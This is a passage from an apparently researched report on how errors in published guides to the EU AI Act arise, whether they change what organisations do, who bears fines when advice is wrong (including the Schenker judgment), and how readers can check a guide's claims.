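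The sample would have to be much larger than fifteen. A rough formula for the number of guides needed is n = z² × p(1 − p)/d², where d is the acceptable margin of error. To measure an error rate of about 13% to within five percentage points, a researcher needs 174 guides. For a rate of about 30%, the researcher needs 323. There may not be that many separate guides to the guidelines, in which case the researcher could check them all and avoid sampling error.

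The study should report the share of readers who see an error as well as the share of guides that contain one. Mondaq's reprint of the WilmerHale post exposes new readers to the same error without adding a new guide. If the two guides with clear errors had 10,000 readers each and the other thirteen had 1,000 each, 61% of all readings would be of a guide with a clear error. If the readerships were reversed, the figure would be under 2%. Publishers rarely disclose their readership, so a researcher would probably have to estimate it from search rankings, links and newsletter subscriptions.

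Two people should score every guide separately, preferably without knowing who published it. Their raw agreement can look better than it is, because most statements are right and two careless coders would often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two coders each mark 10% of the guides as wrong, they will agree on 82% by chance alone. Actual agreement of 90% then gives a kappa of only 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement. In the study of corrected errors in EU law mentioned earlier, Gracia reports 95.8% agreement on which errors were serious and a kappa of 0.92. But both readers were the same AI model, so they could easily have made the same mistakes.

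Coders will have real disagreements about legal texts. Bird & Bird says the 10^23 criterion acts as a "rebuttable presumption", while Orrick says the final guidelines no longer mention presumptions. Both count as right here, because both make clear that the figure is not conclusive. A stricter coder could mark either firm wrong, since the guidelines use both kinds of wording. The researcher should set coding rules for such cases before anyone reads the guides, and should publish those rules, as Virgolin and colleagues did with the instructions for their AI systems.

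Finally, the study needs a separate rate for consequential errors, which depend on the reader. Steptoe's unqualified version of the 10^23 criterion, for instance, matters to the developer of a small, versatile model but not to the developer of a large chatbot. A researcher could describe a few typical readers in advance, such as a start-up with a model just below 10^23 FLOP, a bank that fine-tunes someone else's model and a developer close to 10^25. The coders would then compare what each reader would do after reading the guide with what the law requires. The bank should be on the list because of errors like the one in RegImpact's summary. According to the summary, readers who "built or deployed" a general-purpose model have new duties to document how it works, but those duties belong to the model's provider. A bank that only uses a chatbot and believed the summary could spend weeks trying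 to document a model it knows almost nothing about.

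## Do wrong guides change what organisations do?

Wrong guides probably do sometimes change what organisations do, but no published study seems to have traced a decision about AI law to a mistake in a guide. The best evidence comes from older laws, mainly American employment law. Even there, researchers have found it easier to show that advisers exaggerated than that employers acted on the exaggeration.

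### The inflated threat of wrongful discharge

Most American employees work "at will", meaning their employer can dismiss them without good cause. In the 1970s and 1980s, courts in many states began to accept an exception called the implied contract. If a company's handbook said that it dismissed people only for good cause, a court could treat this as a promise, and an employee fired without good cause could sue.

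Edelman, Abraham and Erlanger (1992), in *Professional Construction of Law*, compared the risk this posed to employers with what professionals wrote about it. They estimated the actual risk from published court cases in six states, then analysed articles in personnel and law journals. They found a "striking disparity" between the two, with the journals making the risk look much bigger than the cases did.

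In *Bulletproofing the Workplace*, a study of the advice that employers' lawyers give, Bisom-Rapp (1999) summarises the explanation by Edelman and her co-authors. They argued that lawyers inflated the threat of these lawsuits and then claimed they could contain it, which created a market for their services.

Published cases are an imperfect measure of risk because many disputes settle without a published decision. An employer that paid $50,000 to avoid a trial would not appear in the survey, but a lawyer who had negotiated ten such payments would remember them when writing an article. The journals may therefore have been less wrong about the total cost of disputes than about the chance of losing in court.

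The study's more important limit for guides to AI law is that it examined articles and cases, not the employers who read the articles. Edelman and colleagues wrote only that the professions' account of the law "may critically affect" how employers respond. The study is good evidence that professional publications can exaggerate the same risk over many articles, but much weaker evidence that any employer changed a policy because of those articles.

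A later study, *The Costs of Wrongful-Discharge Laws* (Autor, Donohue and Schwab, 2006), did measure employers' behaviour. It found that employment fell by 0.8 to 1.7% in states whose courts adopted the implied-contract exception. Employers evidently responded, but the cause could have been the real cost of the new lawsuits, an exaggerated idea of that cost, or both.

Comparing states can't easily separate these causes. A national personnel magazine reached managers in every state, including those whose courts had rejected the exception. If its warnings made all of them equally reluctant to hire, employment would fall everywhere, and comparing states would not reveal the effect. The comparison would detect the effect of exaggeration only if the exaggeration was worse in states that had changed their law, for example because local lawyers held seminars about the new decisions.

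### Why employers listen to lawyers

Bisom-Rapp studied the training materials and articles that employment lawyers published in the 1990s. Some lawyers wrote directly for managers. One asked in an article whether the reader's company could become "the victim of judicial blackmail", warned of frivolous lawsuits and then recommended changes to company practices. Other lawyers taught courses for their colleagues, and the course materials ran to hundreds of pages. An opinion about the law could thus reach an employer who had never read the materials, through a lawyer who had taken the course.

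She thought employers follow this advice "to a great, but admittedly imperfect, extent". They had good reasons to, since a company that documents its decisions is better placed if someone sues, and visible procedures may also make complaints and government audits less likely. Personnel managers gained influence inside their companies when the law looked threatening, so they were receptive to the advice.

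Personnel managers promoted formal grievance procedures for non-union staff before employment lawyers did. This makes it harder to tell whether a guide caused what a company did after reading it, because a manager may already have wanted the new procedure and used an alarming article to get the budget for it. A compliance officer who wants a bigger AI governance team could do the same with an alert about fines.

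The most specific figures on where such staff learn about the law are from 1995, when the Bureau of National Affairs, a publisher of legal and business news, surveyed human resource executives. According to Bisom-Rapp, 55% said their companies relied more on lawyers than in 1989, 93% had lawyers review at least some personnel policies, and 66% consulted lawyers about new laws. The remaining third presumably learned about new laws elsewhere, such as from workshops and articles, or not at all.

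These figures are three decades old and concern a different law. They are also self-reported, and the executives may have overstated their diligence. There seem to be no comparable figures for AI law. Surveys that ask whether a company has "started preparing" for the AI Act would not provide them, because preparing can mean anything from reading an alert to hiring ten people.

A useful survey would record what a company had bought, changed or postponed, and which document persuaded it. Researchers would then compare that document with the law, because even detailed answers would otherwise be hard to interpret. For example, a company that stopped work on its high-risk paperwork in May 2026 might have believed a guide that wrongly said the deadline had already moved, or it might have read correctly that a delay was likely and decided to take the risk.

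### Caution that nobody can see

In *Skewing the Results*, Langevoort and Rasmussen (1997) offered a theory, without data, of why a business lawyer would overstate a legal risk to a client. The simplest part of the theory is that a lawyer who says a plan is possible, but only with careful legal management, can bill more hours than one who says it is plainly legal or plainly illegal.

Even apart from fees, lawyers also have a reason to err on the side of caution, because clients can see some of their mistakes but not others. If a lawyer approves a plan and a court later finds it unlawful, the client will notice, but if the lawyer warns against a lawful plan and the client drops it, nobody finds out that the warning was wrong. The same is true if the client goes ahead with expensive precautions and nothing bad happens, because the precautions seem to have worked.

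Langevoort and Rasmussen expected lawyers to overstate a risk most when it is perceptible but not probable, since a large risk leaves little room for exaggeration and a tiny one is hard to exaggerate. They expected less overstatement when rival lawyers can inspect the advice and win the client by being less timid. Published guides meet that condition better than private advice does, because anyone can compare two firms' alerts on the same guidelines. This may be one reason why the errors in guides to the AI Act don't consistently make the law look stricter.

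The theory also suggests that researchers are likely to miss cases where a wrong guide leads to needless work. A company that breaks a rule may hear about it from a regulator, a customer or a journalist, but one that spends €30,000 on unnecessary documents has no reason to suspect a mistake and may recommend the guide to others. Known cases would therefore probably include too few examples of needless work, even if it were the most common effect.

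### Can a mistaken belief become the law?

An error in a guide normally stays an error, however many people repeat it. But some laws are so vague that courts look at what organisations do when deciding what the law requires. Lauren Edelman, the first author of the 1992 study, developed a theory of this called legal endogeneity. Seron (2018), reviewing Edelman's 2016 book *Working Law*, describes it as a process in which a law takes its meaning partly from beliefs common among the people and organisations it is supposed to control.

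The theory describes a sequence, which Edelman illustrated with American civil rights law:

1. Congress banned discrimination at work in 1964 but did not define it.
2. Personnel managers, lawyers, consultants and insurers told employers that the law was uncertain and dangerous.
3. Employers adopted the remedies these advisers recommended, such as anti-discrimination policies, training and complaint procedures.
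4. Managers came to treat complaints as problems of personality or poor management, which they could settle without mentioning anyone's rights.
5. Judges began to mention the procedures in their decisions, then to consider them relevant, and finally to accept their existence as evidence that the employer had complied.

Edelman based the last step on a random sample of civil rights cases from 1969 to 2014 and a close reading of important decisions. According to Seron, judges increasingly deferred to employers' procedures without examining whether these worked, whatever the judges' political ideology. The procedures seem to impress other people too. In one experiment that the review describes, participants saw a company's diversity statement together with data showing that the company failed to promote women and minorities, and still rated it as fair.

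If the theory is right, wrong advice about the law can later become fairly good advice. A consultant who told employers in 1975 that the law required a complaint procedure would have been wrong, because the statute contained no such requirement. But by 1998 the Supreme Court had made such procedures part of a defence against some harassment claims, so an employer without one was in real legal danger.

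*Political Economy and Working Law* (2019), an essay on Edelman's book, objects that managers do not always do harm when they translate the law into their own procedures. A complaint procedure can be mostly symbolic in one company and get a harasser dismissed in another. Judges may also have deferred to procedures for reasons unrelated to what consultants had written, such as wanting fewer trials. And if courts keep ruling for employers, advisers can't exaggerate the legal risk indefinitely, since clients eventually notice that few plaintiffs win.

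The theory also fits some parts of AI law much better than others. Courts are unlikely to treat 10^25 FLOP as a speed because several law firms wrote "per second", or to adopt a guide's mistake about a date or about the rule that a provider notifies the Commission. The theory fits open-ended terms better, such as "state of the art" in the AI Act's duty to evaluate models. If nearly every developer adopted the same three benchmarks because a popular guide recommended them, a regulator could easily come to treat those benchmarks as the normal standard, even if better tests existed.

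### The consent emails of 2018

In the weeks before 25 May 2018, when the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect, companies across Europe sent large numbers of emails asking people for permission to stay in touch. Many warned that anyone who did not click a button would be removed from the mailing list. This is probably the best-known case of organisations doing unnecessary work because of a new technology law.

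The GDPR raised the standard for consent. A pre-ticked box, for example, no longer counted. But consent was only one of six legal grounds for using personal data, and a company whose customers had already given valid consent didn't have to ask again. British companies could also rely on an older rule that let them send existing customers offers about similar products, as long as the customers could refuse at the start and in every message.

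The UK's regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, tried to correct the misunderstanding. In August 2017 the Information Commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, explained in a series of posts on GDPR myths that consent was only one way to comply. The office stated in its guidance that companies did not automatically have to refresh all their consents. In May 2018 the deputy commissioner, Steve Wood, asked companies to check whether they needed fresh consent before sending another email.

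Some of the emails were unlawful as well as unnecessary. A company without permission to send someone marketing usually couldn't email them to ask for it, because the regulator counted the request as marketing. In March 2017 the regulator fined the airline Flybe £70,000 for emailing 3.3 million people who had already opted out of marketing, asking whether their details were correct. It fined Honda £13,000 for about 290,000 emails asking people about their marketing preferences. Honda had considered these emails customer service that would help it comply with data protection law.

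The Honda case is unusually informative because the company explained its mistake. It misunderstood the law and broke a rule by acting on that misunderstanding. The case does not show whether the misunderstanding came from a guide, an outside adviser, a colleague or no particular source.

The whole wave is hard to explain for the same reason. Denham's posts are good evidence that false claims about consent were circulating, and marketing agencies could make money from campaigns to collect fresh permission. But some companies had kept poor records and couldn't prove they had valid consent, so asking again was sensible. Others may have wanted to clear old addresses from their lists, or may have copied their competitors. A cautious lawyer who knew the rules perfectly could also have recommended an email, because the maximum fine had just risen to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever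 was higher.

Mistaken advice therefore seems likely to have caused some of the emails, but nobody knows whether it caused a tenth of them or most. As an example of the harm, if a shop with 100,000 addresses threatened to delete everyone who did not answer, and 10% answered, it gave up 90,000 customers it could lawfully contact.

### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 is a better-studied case that concerns AI directly. According to *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026), employers may not use an automated employment decision tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The city has enforced the law since July 2023.

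The main calculation in an audit is the impact ratio, which is the rate at which the tool selects one group divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. If a CV-sorter recommends 40% of men and 28% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.7. American employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. But according to *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), Local Law 144 imposes no legal obligations when an audit finds a disparity. A guide that told employers to switch off any tool with a ratio of 0.7 would go beyond this law, although a discrimination lawyer might still recommend doing so because of other laws.

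Other questions have no clear answer. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on the difficulties of auditing AI, points out that the rules leave open whether the audit should cover the tool alone or the whole hiring decision it feeds into. Two guides could therefore give opposite advice on this without either being wrong.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators visited the websites of 391 employers, as a job applicant would, and looked for the documents that the law requires. They found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3.3%). This fits an earlier count of only 19 published audits in the law's first six months, cited in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*.

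Wright and colleagues explained that an employer with no published audit may still be complying with the law, so their findings don't show that more than 95% of the employers broke it. The law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and the city's rules define this narrowly. For example, a score falls under the law if it counts for more than any other criterion, but not if a recruiter gives it the same weight as an interview. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools are covered, and don't have to publish the decision. An applicant who finds no audit therefore can't tell whether the employer uses no tool, uses one that is exempt, or is ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues called this "null compliance".

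The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement of the law in a report published in December 2025. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 cases of potential non-compliance. The department received only two complaints about such tools between July 2023 and June 2025.

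Neither investigation isolates the effect of legal advice. The students could see an employer's website but not any memo explaining why no audit was posted there. The Comptroller's auditors were checking the department's work, so they had no reason to ask which alerts the companies had read. To measure the effect, a researcher would need to know which tools each employer used, what its advisers had said about them, and what similar employers did without that advice.

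Accurate guides and legal advice could also have led to the low numbers. A lawyer could correctly tell a client that the definition is narrow, that the law doesn't cover a tool if the recruiter gives real weight to other criteria, and that the city rarely checks. The client might then change how it uses the score and publish nothing.

An incomplete description of the fines could affect whether an employer gets an audit. *Designing for Ethical AI* describes penalties that start at $500 for a first violation and increase after that. The law also treats each day of unlawful use as a separate violation, and each one after the first can cost up to $1,500. Thirty days of use could therefore cost up to $500 + 29 × $1,500 = $44,000, before any penalties for missing notices. An employer that had read only about the $500 would probably decide an audit wasn't worth the money.

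### Do companies need an AI literacy certificate?

The duty in the AI Act that applies to the most companies does not depend on compute. Under Article 4, as it applied from 2 February 2025, providers and deployers of AI systems had to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. The measures had to take account of what the staff already knew and what they used the systems for. The duty covered even a small accounting firm whose employees drafted letters with a chatbot, so anyone selling courses had a great many potential customers.

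Training companies advertised courses on Article 4, many of which end with a certificate. The Commission said in its questions and answers on the duty that companies do not need a certificate or have to test their employees' knowledge, and that they can keep an internal record of what they have done. But it warned that simply asking staff to read a system's instructions might not be enough.

A training provider that advertised "Article 4 requires certified training" would contradict this, but one that advertised "our certificate helps you document your training" would not, because a certificate is a good record. A manager who reads both advertisements in a hurry may miss the difference and buy the course either way. Claims that an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate proves compliance with the Act could lead to the same kind of purchase at a much higher price.

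Counting every certificate sold wouldn't show how many buyers had been misled, because some companies would have bought the course anyway. Their employees were pasting customers' data into chatbots and needed to learn not to. The guide was still useful to these companies, even though it misstated the law.

When the Commission proposed the 2026 amendment in November 2025, it wanted to replace companies' AI literacy duty under Article 4 with a duty on itself and the member states to encourage AI literacy. A headline about that proposal could have persuaded a company to cancel its training months before any change in the law. A guide from 2025 should be judged by the original Article 4, but a company deciding what to do now needs the current consolidated text.

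### What each kind of error could change

Errors in guides can be sorted by what they would lead a reader to do. The evidence for each effect is of a different quality:

| Effect on the reader | Example of the error | What is observed | What is inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does needless work | Every customer must give fresh consent | Companies sent unnecessary emails | That guides persuaded them |
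| Misses a duty or breaks a rule | Asking for consent is not marketing | Honda misunderstood the rule and paid a fine | Where Honda's belief came from |
| Acts at the wrong time | Model providers have until August 2026 to comply | A news story contained the claim | That any provider waited |
| Does nothing differently | The wrong adoption date for an amendment | A briefing contained the date | That readers had no use for it |

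Both observed effects on behaviour come from data protection law. Guides to the AI Act contain documented errors that could plausibly mislead some readers, but no company is known to have said that it did something because a guide told it to. This is also true of the most technical errors, such as leaving private synthetic data out of a compute total or misapplying the one-third rule for modified models. The arithmetic shows that these errors could change a classification, but not whether they have done so.

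The same error can also affect organisations differently. If a guide wrongly says that anyone who fine-tunes a model becomes a provider, a bank may write technical documentation it doesn't need. A start-up may abandon its product, which is a much larger loss and even harder to observe. A company that had no plans to fine-tune a model will change nothing.

The number of readers an error can affect matters at least as much as how serious it is. Suppose 2,000 companies read an alert with the wrong start date for model providers' duties, and 1,950 of them only use other firms' models, so the date doesn't affect them. Of the 50 providers, perhaps 40 have lawyers who check the Act, and only four of the others release a model in the year concerned. The error then misleads four companies, or 0.2% of readers, though each could miss a legal duty for months.

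Now suppose the alert also wrongly says that every company using AI needs a literacy certificate. This claim would apply to all 2,000 readers. If 5% believe it and pay €2,000 each for a certificate, those 100 companies waste €200,000 in total. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the errors an engineer would find most embarrassing may not cost readers the most.

### Why the damage may be small

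Wrong guides probably have little effect on the companies the AI Act's toughest rules were written for. Training a model with more than 10^25 FLOP costs millions, so few companies do it. These companies employ lawyers and policy staff who read the Act itself, and many took part in the consultations on the Code of Practice. They are unlikely to miss their duties because a client alert had the wrong unit.

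This argument is convincing for the largest developers but weaker for smaller organisations. Hundreds of models were trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, some of them by university groups or small companies. Even more firms adapt other people's models, and employers who use AI to sort CVs may have no AI specialist. Specialists also make mistakes. The lawyers who defined training compute as operations per second work for firms that companies hire for their knowledge of the law.

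The more general defence of guides is that they prevent mistakes. Without a guide, few managers would read the AI Act's 113 articles and the Commission's guidelines. Most would rely on a headline or on what someone said in a meeting, and they would probably be wrong more often than the guides are. Nine of the fifteen guides in the small count had no error or overstatement on any of the five points, including points that other writers have got wrong.

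A fair test would compare people who read a guide with similar people who had none. Suppose 300 of 1,000 companies would classify their model or system wrongly on their own, but only 120 would after reading a guide. If an error in the guide misled 20 of those 120, which would otherwise have been right, the guide caused 20 mistakes and prevented 200. Someone collecting examples of bad guidance might find a few of the 20 but would not find the 200, because companies have no mistake to report when they avoid one.

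Nobody has these numbers for a real guide, but an inexpensive experiment could supply part of the comparison. A researcher could randomly assign compliance officers a correct guide, the same guide with one error, or no guide, then ask them to classify a few fictional companies. The results would show how many officers the error misleads and how many the rest of the guide helps, but not what their employers would have spent or whether a colleague would have caught the mistake.

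## Who pays for a wrong guide, and what corrects it?

An organisation that breaks the AI Act because it followed a wrong guide will probably have to pay the fine itself. The EU's Court of Justice has refused to accept a lawyer's mistake as an excuse in competition law, and the writer of a published guide usually owes its readers no compensation. The best protection is to check the guide before acting on it, since errors are often easy to find.

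### When can the Commission fine a provider?

Under the current text on the European Commission's *Article 101* page, the Commission may fine the provider of a general-purpose model only if it finds that the provider "intentionally or negligently" broke the Act's rules, ignored a request from the Commission, refused access to the model, or supplied incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

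One error in a guide can cause two breaches. Suppose the developer of the 70-billion-parameter model leaves out its private synthetic data because a guide did, and so never notifies the Commission. If it then reports a total of 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP in reply to a formal request, it commits a second breach by supplying incorrect information.

When the Commission sets a fine under Article 101, it has to consider the nature, gravity and duration of the breach and take account of commitments under a code of practice. The article contains no provision on bad advice. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

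The provider can explain itself first. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), it has at least 21 days to reply to the Commission's preliminary findings, and its outside lawyers and technical experts can see documents in the file. An honest mistake will probably come up even earlier, in the informal "technical compliance dialogues" that the Commission has described as its AI Office's first tool of choice. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the AI Office may use its formal powers if a dialogue doesn't resolve its concerns.

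Article 101 applies only to model providers. National authorities can fine most other companies, such as a seller of CV-sorting software, under Article 99. That article lists intent and negligence among the factors to consider.

### The Schenker judgment

The leading case on mistaken legal advice is Schenker (C-681/11), which the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) decided in June 2013. The CJEU's press release, *Legal advice given by a law firm* (2013), sets out the facts. Schenker and 30 other freight companies belonged to an Austrian group that agreed prices. An Austrian court declared the group a "minor cartel" in 1996, and a law firm specialising in competition law advised that it was therefore not prohibited. Both the court and the firm overlooked EU law. When the Austrian competition authority took the companies to court, a Vienna court found that they were not at fault,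 partly because they had asked lawyers first.

The CJEU disagreed. European Law Blog's *The principle of fault in EU competition law* (2013) quotes its test, under which a company is at fault if it "cannot be unaware" that its conduct restricts competition, even if it doesn't realise it is breaking the law. Companies that agree prices with their competitors know they are restricting competition, so it didn't matter that they thought this was legal.

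The Court left an exception for legitimate expectations, a principle that protects people who relied on what an authority told them. But the company needs "precise assurances" from the competent authority, so a lawyer's advice does not qualify. The Austrian decision didn't help either, because national authorities have no power to declare that conduct complies with EU competition law.

Advocate General Juliane Kokott, who advised the Court on the case, had proposed a more lenient rule. She would have excused a company that relied in good faith on an independent lawyer who specialised in EU competition law, had an accurate account of the facts and gave advice that was not manifestly wrong. Stanley's *Ignorance is bliss*, written for English solicitors, explains that the freight companies would have lost under her rule too, because their lawyers did not specialise in EU law.

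Wrong or incomplete legal advice didn't reduce the fine either. When the case returned to Austria, the Supreme Court held in December 2013 that such advice is not a mitigating circumstance, according to Mondaq's *Austrian Supreme Court hands down final judgment following preliminary ruling by ECJ*.

Sanchez-Graells (2013), in *CJEU gives blow to competition lawyers*, objected that companies might stop paying for advice that cannot protect them, and that specialist lawyers might struggle to get insurance. The first worry seems exaggerated, because good advice still keeps a company from breaking the law. But under the judgment, a company that spent a lot of money trying to comply fares much the same as one that never sought advice.

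### How far does Schenker apply to AI?

No court is known to have ruled on Article 101, but it uses the same words, "intentionally or negligently", as the competition rule in Schenker. The CJEU has already applied the Schenker test to another technology law, the GDPR, in *Case C-807/21* (2023), about the German property company Deutsche Wohnen. The court held that authorities can impose GDPR fines only for intentional or negligent breaches, and cited Schenker by analogy for the rule that a company is at fault if it "could not be unaware of the infringing nature of its conduct". A company can be at fault even if its managers didn't know about the breach.

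Under this test, a provider that trained a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP and never notified the Commission would have a weak excuse if it had relied on a client alert that said "per second". The Act states the threshold in a single sentence, and a company that can fund such a training run has the means to check it. The rule on private synthetic data is harder to find, but the Commission has published it.

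It is less certain what a court would do where the law is unclear, for example on whether a distilled model inherits its parent's classification. *Ignorantia legis non excusat and the demise of national procedural autonomy* (2014), a journal article on Schenker, concludes that the Court appears to have ruled out mistakes of law as a defence altogether. JD Supra's *Obtaining legal advice is not a shield* limits this to cases where the breach is rather obvious. A European Law Blog post raised the possibility that the Court's test might even be more lenient than Kokott's in complicated cases. That is plausible, because a company can more easily be unaware of a breach when experts disagree about whether it is one, but under Kokott's test it would still have borne the risk of acting in an unclear legal situation.

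A published guide would fail even Kokott's test. Her exception covered advice based on an accurate description of the company's own situation, and law firms write client alerts without knowing anything about the reader's model.

Real work towards compliance may count for more than advice. Berlin's data protection authority fined Deutsche Wohnen about €14.5 million over an archive that could not delete tenants' data, but a Berlin court cut the fine to €900,000 in June 2026. The company had spent more than €4 million on a new system before the GDPR applied, though the court thought it could have finished sooner, according to Latham & Watkins' *Berlin Regional Court I Largely Overturns Multi-Million Euro GDPR Fine* (2026).

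Latham & Watkins, which represented Deutsche Wohnen, expects the ruling to matter for AI Act fines because the EU largely modelled them on GDPR fines. The Berlin data protection authority (BlnBDI) celebrates the finding of a breach in its press release, *Landgericht Berlin bestätigt Verstoß der Deutsche Wohnen SE gegen die Datenschutz-Grundverordnung (DSGVO)* (2026), but does not mention that the court reduced the fine. Both sides could still appeal when the court ruled, according to MLex's *Deutsche Wohnen's 2019 GDPR fine cut from €14.5m to €0.9m* (2026).

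### Is it safer to rely on the Commission?

A provider is much safer relying on the Commission's guidelines than on a law firm's summary of them. The guidelines don't bind the courts, but the Commission, which would impose the fine, has said it will base its enforcement on them. It can therefore give the kind of assurance that the Austrian authorities in Schenker could not.

Such an assurance doesn't have to be a formal decision. In a dispute over a tax scheme, the Commission accepted that its earlier declarations had given companies a legitimate expectation that the scheme was lawful, according to *Can Answers to Parliamentary Questions*, an article on state aid law. VATupdate's *Good things to remember about the EU principles* (2020) similarly concludes from tax cases that a reasonably prudent business should not have to pay penalties or interest if it relied on a clear opinion from the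 tax authority.

The European Commission says on its website that it doesn't expect notice from providers of models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, unless it has designated the model. Even if the wording of the EU AI Act requires notice of an exceptionally capable model below that threshold, the Commission would find it awkward to fine a provider for following its own guidance. The provider should save a dated copy of the page, since a law firm's paraphrase wouldn't support the same argument.

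This protection has limits. The European Commission wrote that it will always need to assess cases individually, and its *Legal notice* for the AI Act website warns that the information is "not necessarily comprehensive, complete, accurate or up to date". A general answer published under that warning may not be precise enough to count as an assurance. A written answer from the AI Office about the provider's own model would be stronger evidence.

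### Disclaimers and claims against advisers

Most guides come with a disclaimer. Capgemini (2026), a consultancy, describes the scenarios in its AI Act infographic as "illustrative only" and adds that the publication is not legal advice. A disclaimer makes no difference to a regulator, which looks at what the company that used the guide did, but it matters if that company wants compensation from the publisher.

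Whether the reader can get compensation depends on national law. In the English case *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963), an advertising agency lost money after relying on a bank's careless reference for one of its clients. Britain's highest court held that people who give careless information can be liable to someone who relies on it, even without a contract. But the agency lost the case because the bank had given the reference "without responsibility". A company that relied on a free alert with a clear disclaimer would face a similar problem.

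A client that paid for advice on its own model is in a better position. It would typically have to show that the adviser was careless and that this caused a loss. If a lawyer reviewing the 70-billion-parameter model overlooks the private synthetic data and tells the developer that it has no duty to notify, the developer might claim for a fine and the cost of dealing with the investigation. It would struggle to claim the cost of the model evaluations, because the law would have required those anyway. A bank whose lawyer wrongly told it to document someone else's model has a simpler claim for the wasted work, but it may never find out that the advice was wrong.

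The Commission argued in Schenker that a client's right to sue its lawyer was compensation enough. Kokott disagreed because such claims are very uncertain and winning one doesn't remove the stigma of the fine (quoted in Sanchez-Graells, 2013, *Not worth the paper it is written on*).

### Official answers and consolidated texts

In October 2025 the European Commission opened the AI Act Service Desk, a team that answers questions sent through an online form. *Commission launches AI Act Service Desk and Single Information Platform* (2025) also announced a compliance checker and the AI Act Explorer, a browsable copy of the law. The Commission promises only to "try to correct" errors that people report. It doesn't seem to have published how many it has corrected or how often the Service Desk's answers are right.

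Some published answers were out of date. In April 2026 the European Commission still told readers that guidelines on classifying high-risk systems "should be published in February 2026". According to The EU AI Act Newsletter's *The August Countdown*, they later appeared as a draft for comment. An undated official FAQ says the template for summarising training data is still in development, but Chambers' *The EU AI Act and General Purpose AI* was already recommending it in October 2025.

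The Explorer is the best place to start for the wording of the law. It shows the Act as amended up to 27 July 2026 and marks new and amended passages. It is good enough to catch most errors in guides, but only the Official Journal is legally authentic, so a lawyer in a dispute would use the Journal.

A quick look at the AI Act's text is enough to correct INNOQ's *Article 100*, a page from the software consultancy's AI Act browser. The page puts the fines for model providers in Article 100 instead of Article 101, and adds a higher maximum of 7% of turnover for withholding information, which Article 101 does not contain.

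The Future of Life Institute's *Article 101* reproduces the article accurately, but the publisher's label above the text wrongly gives 2 August 2025 as the date it came into force, citing Article 113(b). That provision makes an exception for Article 101, so the fines under Article 101 started a year later.

### Do correction notices and technical reviews work?

Official corrections don't reach everyone who writes about the law. On 24 August 2026, four weeks after the amendment took effect, *EU AI Act's €35M Fines Hit Unprepared Firms August 2, 2026* (Mills, 2026) reported that full enforcement for high-risk systems had begun that month. Mills was right that the AI Office had gained new powers, but the high-risk rules don't start until December 2027. Official sources had the new dates, including *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian regulator. Mills relied partly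 on a readiness survey from April, when August was still the legal deadline, which may explain the mistake.

A dated notice on an old guide would at least warn people who read it directly. Version labels help AI models choose the right text, but no study seems to have tested them on people who read guides to AI law. The law firm Osborne Clarke does this well in its marked-up copy of the Act, which includes a line stating that the coloured changes are only proposals and the date of the last update. Someone who received a single page with that line would know that the changes were not yet law.

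Nobody seems to have tested technical review of legal guides either, but the small count of fifteen guides gives a rough idea of what it could catch. An engineer would probably have noticed the two wrong units at once but would have had no reason to doubt the two wrong statements about enforcement. A guide therefore needs an engineer to check the numbers and a lawyer to check the articles and dates. The engineer's check would take a few minutes for most alerts.

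### How to check a sentence

Readers can do a similar check on Quinn Emanuel's client alert of 25 March 2026. It states that a model is likely to count as general-purpose if its training took more than "10²³ floating point operations per second" and it can generate language, images or video.

1. **Find the article.** Article 3(63) of the Act defines a general-purpose AI model and contains no number. The number comes from paragraph 17 of the Commission's guidelines, so it is official guidance and not part of the law.
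2. **Check the version and date.** The alert is newer than the final guidelines of July 2025 and correctly uses their figure, not the draft's. The Commission's download page doesn't mention a later version.
3. **Check the unit and exponent.** The exponent is correct. The unit is wrong, because Article 3(67) defines a floating-point operation without any reference to time. A quick calculation also shows that something is off: at 10^15 operations a second each, it would take 100 million H100 chips to reach 10^23 per second. The reader should delete "per second" and write FLOP, the form recommended for totals.
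4. **Separate duty from advice.** The firm was right to write "likely", since the criterion is indicative and has exceptions in both directions. The duties themselves are in Article 53 and apply to every general-purpose model, whatever its training compute.
5. **Ask which decision depends on it.** A bank that only uses a chatbot has nothing to decide here. The company with 1,000 H100s from the earlier example has to decide whether to prepare technical documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of its training data, and the wrong unit would lead it to do none of these.

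A reader in a hurry can start with the fifth step, and skip the other four if no decision depends on the sentence.
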